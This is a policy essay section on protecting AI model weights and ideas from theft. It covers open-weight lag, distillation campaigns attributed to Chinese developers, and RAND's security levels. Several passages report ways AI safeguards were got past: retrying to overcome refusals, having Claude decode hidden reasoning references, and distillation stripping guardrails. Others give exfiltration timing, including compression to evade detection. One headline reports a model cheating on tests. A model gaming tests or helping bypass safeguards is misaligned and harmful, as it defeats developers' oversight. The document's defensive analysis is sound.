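*AI 2027* assumes that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In the scenario's summary, the central Chinese project has 10% of the world total, about as much as one top American company. In the longer text, the project has only 40% of China's computing power at the time of the theft, which would be about 5% of the world total. Either way, it could run a great many copies of Agent-2.

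The benefit can be worked out roughly from the authors' figures. They attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If Agent-2 triples the first half and leaves the other unchanged, the overall pace is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2,

or twice the pace without it. A thief with fewer chips would gain less than that, but the gain would not shrink in proportion, because extra copies bring diminishing returns. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce the authors compare to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

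A stolen copy also becomes outdated. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights daily and has Agent-3 within about a month of the theft. If the theft made the two projects equal and the thief then advanced at half the leader's speed, the leader would be three months ahead again after six months. A single theft would then erase the lead only temporarily. But Aschenbrenner doubts that the leader could count on having more chips, because he thinks China may be able to build very large data centres more easily than the United States.

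### Open-weight models arrive within months

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. By 2026, anyone could download a model that was months behind the best ones. A thief might therefore gain only a short head start on people who waited for a comparable model to be released.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

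Hacking is the most important ability to consider when assessing model theft, and several groups have measured it separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, rated models by how long their tasks would take human experts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a newer estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

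| Source | What it measured | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated company network | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking tasks, rated by human working time | 5.7 months |
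| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates are close, considering how differently the groups worked, but the trend is less clear. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly from its 2023–2025 figure of three months, while AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking shrank from its 2025 figure of six to ten months. The gap has been much longer in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one set of machine-learning tests, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

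All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts, which may run the open models badly.

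How long an open model takes to match a closed model's score is also different from how far it is behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. Epoch AI's average distance was 8 points on its own index, which is about seven months of progress with the frontier rising by 14 points a year.

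The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The headline of The Next Web's article, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, therefore overstates how capable open-weight models are, though its claim about safety has more support. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, said in the article that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

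This weakens the race argument even if nobody steals anything. If a leader stopped work for six months, anyone could download a model about as good as its own by the end. Aschenbrenner's example of six extra months for alignment research would use up the whole measured lead. Security can protect the leader's chance to take those months, but it can't provide the one to two years he considered a reasonable margin.

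### Counting the months

Suppose a developer finishes a model and keeps it in-house for three months. It then sells access, and four months after that, someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The developer has had at most seven months of exclusive use. If a thief copies the weights one month after training ends, the developer loses six of those months.

Suppose a developer releases a model *h* months after training ends, and an equal open model comes out *g* months after that. A theft *t* months after training ends shortens the developer's exclusivity by *h* + *g* − *t* months, or not at all if the open model is already out.

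| Case | Theft after 1 month | Theft after 4 months | Theft after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at once, matched 4 months later | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Held 3 months, matched 4 months after release | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Held 3 months, matched 7 months after release | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Seven months is a maximum because a competitor could get there sooner through its own research. Keeping the model in-house delays an equivalent open model only to the extent that open developers learn from the released product, as some do by training on its answers. If they would have reached the same level just as soon without it, keeping the model in-house causes no delay.

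Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release in April 2026. In August, Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 and at first gave it only to selected security partners. By October 1, the weights were available for download, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic tested both models on writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By this measure, someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had it for four to six months before everyone else could download a comparable model. However, the test covers only a small part of what the two models can do, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open models.

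The example also gives a rough idea of how much time security can save. If there is a 20% chance of theft, spread evenly over the seven months, a theft would lose 3.5 months on average, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 months, or about three weeks. Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow a company's research by 10%. Over seven months, that slowdown would also lose 0.7 months, so measures that removed the whole risk would save only as much time as they lost.

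A few things break this tie. Thieves can choose when to strike. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance and debate whether to take Agent-1 or wait for something better. If a thief waited for a strong model and struck soon after training, the developer would lose closer to six months, which raises the expected loss to 1.2 months. On the other side, *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that protection against states would also slow safety research a lot, so a month of lost research may be a month of lost safety work. If a criminal gang steals a dangerous model, the harm it does in six months may have little to do with anyone's research schedule.

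### What has to happen before the months run out

A delay prevents the harm that would have happened during it, but it prevents later harm only if somebody uses the time. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the same safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called such a window an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay.

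A 2023 paper on computing efficiency by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explains why leading developers usually have some time before others catch up. As training gets cheaper, more groups can afford a given ability, while the biggest spenders use the same savings to reach new abilities first. The leaders therefore tend to discover each danger before it spreads, and they can warn everyone else. Abilities also spread in stages. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer match frontier performance within a year, so amateurs may get an ability some months after organisations that can afford a server.

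In the worked example, outside defenders such as hospitals and browser makers get four of the seven months to prepare. Only the developer has the model for the first three months, before its release, and defenders can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. The developer can give them more time by sharing the model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or at least by telling them what it has found.

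Patching software is the most obvious use of the time. Someone has to find a flaw, write the fix and ship it, and then users have to install it, and each step can leave an opening for attackers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so finding flaws faster helps little if updates still arrive slowly. Software companies could use the months to get published fixes to users faster, which would also help against later models. Devices that no longer get updates would stay exposed however long the model was kept from others.

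Organisations also need ordinary defences, such as watching their networks for intruders, because attackers can use open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a company that has defenders and responds to alarms would be a harder target.

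Four months is not long for such work. Papadatos notes that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more hopeful. He thinks systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more, which Papadatos considers overstated. Delangue's point is strongest for defences that spread as software and weakest for places like hospitals, where new equipment and staff training take years.

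Governments could use the time to make rules, but they are slower still. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, doesn't cover open ones so far. The delay will end when someone publishes an open model, so reviewing only closed models does little to prepare for that moment.

Defenders may need a longer delay for biology than for software. Laboratories can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a browser update, and suppliers of made-to-order DNA would need time to screen customers better. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

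### When the objection succeeds

A company that trails the best open models has mostly commercial reasons to protect its weights, because anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* observes that most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight and unprotected. If one of their developers took the lead and kept publishing its weights, every American company would be in the same position, and security at those companies would not delay anyone.

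The objection is much weaker for models that nobody outside the developer has used. Epoch AI counts only models with enough public test results, and notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. A thief who took an unreleased model could be further ahead of the public than any published lag suggests. Aschenbrenner was also worried about this case, since a company would probably use a model that can do AI research on its own projects before selling it. If such models made research much faster, a lead of a few months would be worth more than it is now, because developers would make more progress each month.

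The gap can also widen. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat them. In July, the joint assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for those models. On the Chrome test, it never gained full control of the browser's code, while they did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

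GLM-5.3 closed part of that gap within weeks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. In separate tests on finding flaws in open-source code, original code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model's scores on such tests may therefore overstate how close it is to the frontier.

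Developers of open models can also withhold an ability, which would make it more valuable to protect the closed models that have it. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. It had a programme for selected partners in place by August 14, and less than seven weeks later it had released the model's weights to everyone.

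## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

Anthropic and the US government accuse Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, of training its models on American models' answers. A company can do that, or learn how its rivals build their models, without obtaining their weights. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

### How one model learns from another's answers

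In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them. The mathematics is that of ordinary training. If the teacher answers a request *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ given *x*) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ given *x* and all earlier tokens)],

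where *p* is the probability the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens. *L* falls to zero when the student is certain of every token the teacher chose. The answers make better training material than most web text, because the developer picks the tasks and a strong model has done them well.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Distillers want this text most. An answer might identify a bug on line 40 of a program, while the reasoning shows how to find such bugs.

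The student's developer can also have the teacher score many of the student's attempts at a task, then train the student to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai used Claude to judge its models' outputs. Marking an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained this way could surpass its teacher at some tasks. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). His claim is plausible only for companies that imitate other models without doing their own research.

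### How a student differs from a stolen copy

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those nobody has thought to test. A student model trained on transcripts of the original improves mainly at the kinds of task in those transcripts, and its developer must first have trained a capable model of its own.

The gains spread to other subjects. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either. It gives no figures, but the claim is believable because general reasoning helps with most problems.

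Distillation doesn't copy most of the teacher's safeguards. The transcripts don't include its classifiers or account bans, and a student trained on transcripts without refusals has no refusals to imitate. Its developer can add them, so the safety of the result depends on that developer. A stolen copy at least starts with the original's refusals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also warned in April that distillation can strip away guardrails. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) shows that he meant guardrails against political bias, which are meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking."

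Distillers also can't start until they can use the teacher model, so keeping a model in-house protects it from distillation, though its weights can still be stolen. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected partners.

### The accusations of 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The companies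 allegedly got around regional restrictions through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where requests come from.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Their list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. They also don't show how they know what DeepSeek and Moonshot took.

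Anthropic's September report gives more evidence, though Anthropic competes with the accused companies. The report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
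| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers and that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company.

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. Operators linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

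The campaign seems to have grown quickly. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day in the later count. Part of the increase may be because Anthropic got better at detecting the exchanges.

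Some exchanges in the table may not have become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. The customers probably didn't know that another company was receiving their documents and passwords.

Distillation is attractive because buying a model's answers can be roughly estimated to cost far less than training the model. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens. That would total 151 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, those answers would cost about $2.3 million. Long programming tasks would cost more, but even ten times that sum is less than 5% of the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok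 4.

The distiller still has to pay for its own model. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. They also attribute DeepSeek's success partly to its own technical innovations, so cheap transcripts explain only part of how it caught up.

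### Theft or ordinary practice?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment on the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast. Alibaba had also not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations have no basis in evidence or law, that distillation is a neutral technique companies use everywhere, and that American developers openly distil Chinese models (National Law Review, 2026, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*).

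Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission. DeepSeek's licence permits an American company to distil DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Anthropic forbids companies in China to use Claude at all, and it says the distillers used false identities and stolen payment cards to gain access.

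The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss when it concerns training data in general. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. That makes it awkward for Anthropic to object when others train on Claude's output, though it can still object to the fraud used to obtain it.

For safety, whether the copying was permitted matters less than the model it produces. A student model trained under a paid contract would lack the teacher's classifiers, just as one trained through fake accounts would. A contract could at least require the buyer to add its own safeguards.

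### Stopping distillation without closing the service

A developer can keep weights on a locked-down server, but it has to give customers answers, so it can only try to tell distillers from other customers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), signs of distillation include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. Distillers can adapt to such checks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to another pool.

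Looking for unusually heavy use may also miss smaller campaigns. Fox News reports that Google found campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning, far fewer than Alibaba's. Anthropic says distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

Developers can instead make each answer less useful for copying. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference to the full version. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by opening a new session and having Claude turn the reference back into text. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a related problem at OpenAI, where a flaw let researchers move reasoning between models. The US agencies suggest going further by quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers get or sending their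 requests to a weaker model. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

Safeguards against misuse can also help prevent this kind of copying. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. So a developer's precautions may lead the distiller to use a competitor's model instead. These safeguards also protect only some abilities. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had to work fast, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and government testers had assessed Kimi K3 by the end of July.

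Even perfect defences would not have stopped Z.ai from catching up. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Chrome test, although Anthropic never saw anyone try to distil Mythos Preview. Z.ai probably combined what it took from other models with its own work. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plan to counter distillation will worry Chinese developers much.

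### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A rival can also learn how a developer builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern model design and training, others make a finished model cheaper to run, and a third group improves a model after its main training. The best-known example in the third group is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer.

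A company has a better chance of stopping the leak of a huge file than the leak of an idea, which a person can simply remember. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give away the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

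A company can't restrict its ideas to a few people either, because many engineers need them for their work. Selling a product can also reveal the idea behind it. For example, once a company sells a model that reasons before it answers, competitors know that such models work.

RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, in nine groups that range from hacking and bribery to armed break-ins. All but six also apply to weights. Those six are surveillance from outside the workplace, surveillance within it, reading over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks them. A photograph of a whiteboard may be enough to steal a technique, but it can't capture a terabyte of weights.

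The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, careless settings and former staff. These are the judgments of a small group rather than counts of real thefts, but they fit the fact that researchers talk at conferences and change jobs.

### What a stolen technique is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a developer needs an amount *C* today, then after *m* months of better techniques it needs

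*C* × 2^(−*m*/8).

As techniques improve, the computing power needed to train an equally good model falls to about a third after one year and an eighth after two. A company whose techniques were two years behind the leader's could therefore train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need if it stole everything the leader knew.

The formula also shows how far better techniques could make up for a shortage of chips. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a lead of about 27 months in techniques to match it, because 8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 26.6. One technique that cuts the computing power needed for training by 30% equals about four months of average progress.

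A thief would not necessarily save those four months. If the thief's own researchers would have found the technique within six weeks, the theft saves six weeks. The estimate also covers years in which companies published much of their best work, including the attention-based transformer design. It measures the whole field's progress, and the part that any one company keeps secret is probably smaller.

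Unlike a stolen model, which works at once, a stolen technique is useless without chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every later model the thief trains. RAND therefore considers some insights more valuable than any single model. Techniques applied after the main training are a particular concern because they cost little to use. A small team could use a leaked method to make an open-weight model more capable than its publisher intended, without stealing any weights or training a model from scratch.

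### Dividing up what people know

RAND sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each adding to the one before. They correspond to the five levels it had already defined for weights. A developer also has to protect the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
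| ISL1 | Amateurs | Systems that detect intruders |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | Soundproof rooms, cryptographic barriers between compartments, travel rules |
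| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |

Even for ISL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most such operations.

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. If a company has twelve valuable techniques and all its researchers know all of them, one bribed researcher can give away everything. If the company divides the techniques equally among four separate teams, that researcher can give away only three. But the company loses ideas, because nobody outside management can see that one team's technique would solve another's problem. AI tools can also undo the separation, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's work to another.

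RAND's experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and on the need for compartments and protection against insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Those from intelligence work mostly thought these measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. They also disagreed about the higher levels. Both sides accepted that strict measures improve security but slow research, and they disagreed on whether protecting a company's ideas justified the slowdown.

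RAND takes no position on which ideas a company should keep secret. For safety, deciding whether to keep an idea secret is harder than deciding whether to keep weights secret. RLHF made models both more useful and better at following their developers' intentions. If its inventors had kept it secret, competitors might have progressed more slowly, but their models would have been harder to control.

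### Whom weight security stops

Distillation and stolen techniques mostly help organisations that can already train large models. A criminal gang with one server could run a stolen copy, but it couldn't do much with 100 million transcripts or a better way to train a model from scratch. Protecting the weights is therefore most effective against groups with little computing power. It also keeps a state or a large company from getting a complete copy that works immediately and has no outside safeguards. Such an organisation can still build something similar with months of work and a lot of computing power, though the result may be weaker.

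That is a good reason to protect the weights first, and RAND gives the example of a company that aims for security level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which allegedly distilled Claude, all publish their weights, so a gang that couldn't distill Claude itself can download one of their models.

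## Attackers, levels of protection, and where the companies stand

How well a developer has to protect its model weights depends on who is trying to steal them, because measures that stop a hobbyist using other people's software will not stop an intelligence agency. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts both attackers and defences into five levels, and this scale is now the usual way to rate the security of AI companies.

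### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people for the report, although its concluding chapter gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

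RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret. The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking, such as using stolen passwords, and together contain 15 vectors. The other five cover physical access (7 vectors), recruiting or pressuring people (5), weaknesses specific to AI systems (5), suppliers (3), and eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks (3).

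The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for five grades of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. For example, according to a RAND press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance.

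RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels. If an attack vector scored above 1 for some grade of attacker, RAND put the defence against it in the level meant to stop that grade. Eight vectors scored 1 for every attacker weaker than a state but higher for states. A company that worries only about criminals can leave out the defences against those eight, and RAND suspects that many companies have never considered them.

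The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave their opinions in words, so RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion and not a true average. They also describe a single attempt. Suppose an attack has a 15% chance of working, which RAND would probably score as 1. If ten groups each try it once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

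1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

A company with many enemies may therefore need some defences that its level leaves out.

The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states, which matter most for the race argument. RAND warns that it may have underestimated state attackers. Many of the national security experts said most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a study of public cases would miss them.

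The scores also date from 2024, and AI has probably made weaker attackers more capable since then. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, and an amateur with a model like that may be able to do things that RAND's experts expected only of professionals.

### Five grades of attacker and defence

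RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and protection by security level (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop attackers of the matching capacity and includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Attackers | Who they include | Level meant to stop them | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and better ones who attack at random | SL1 | Regular software updates, multifactor login, commercial security products |
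| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | Professional individual hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort | SL2 | All copies of the weights on a few monitored servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions |
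| OC4: ordinary state operations | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 | Confidential computing, limits on outflow built into hardware |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states | SL5 | Completely isolated networks, supervised access for everyone |

OC4 and OC5 operations differ in effort as well as in skill. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The same agency might run an OC4 operation against one AI company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND is also less confident about SL5 than about the first four security levels. It says that systems at those four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim this for SL5.

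OC3 includes both disgruntled engineers, who already have passwords and access to the building, and crime syndicates, which have to get in from outside. RAND groups them together because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the measures overlap only partly. A single rating could therefore hide that a company is strong against syndicates but weak against insiders.

### How protection gets deeper

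At SL1, a company mostly buys good products and turns on their protections. RAND advises companies at this stage against writing their own security software because they would probably create more weaknesses than they fixed. At SL2, a company has to apply good practice everywhere, which is hard to do without leaving gaps.

Gathering the copies of the weights in a few places is the clearest example. Suppose a company guards its main copy so well that the yearly risk of theft is 1%, but has forgotten a second copy on a research server, where the risk is 20%. The chance of losing at least one copy is

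1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8%.

Halving the risk to the main copy would lower the total risk only to 20.4%, while deleting the forgotten copy would lower it to 1%. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to end the practice.

At SL3, staff can access the weights only through interfaces that resist copying. A good interface makes the number of people with access less important. RAND's experts disagreed about what that number should be. Some thought it had to fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

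At SL4, the most important protections RAND recommends no longer rely on software. Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls that computer could then read them. Confidential computing prevents this with processors that isolate data during computation, so that even the computer's administrator cannot read it.

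RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use with AI models. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed to do. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, which suggests much of the work remains.

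SL5 requires a company to keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in commercial use. Rules on moving data would prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts out of the room. Copies in commercial use are harder to protect, so RAND recommends developing a device for them like the hardware security modules that banks use to guard encryption keys. It would store the weights and respond to requests without releasing the weights. Experts in the 2026 survey ranked a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth.

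RAND also increases the number of independent layers of protection, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If the attacker has a 2% chance of recruiting an administrator who can open every layer, the risk stays above 2% however many layers the company adds.

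### Why a large file is easier to guard

A thief who copies weights over a network has to send the whole file out, and the defender can limit how much data leaves. The time needed is

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted outflow.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and the company limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 20 days. Copying out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 865 gigabytes, would take nearly nine days.

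The extra time matters because the defender keeps looking for intruders. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that it notices within 20 days is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

This margin may be smaller than it seems. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed more than 16-fold with little loss of ability, which would cut a 20-day transfer to about 1.25 days and the chance of noticing it to about 6%. They demonstrated this compression on a model roughly a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and their claims about large models are extrapolations.

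The company could respond by tightening the limit, but to make the theft take 20 days again, it would have to let out only 6.25 gigabytes a day. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 5 kilobytes as plain text, so the tighter limit would allow around 1.25 million answers a day, down from 20 million. That would be too few for a popular commercial service, though a research cluster with no customers could work within it.

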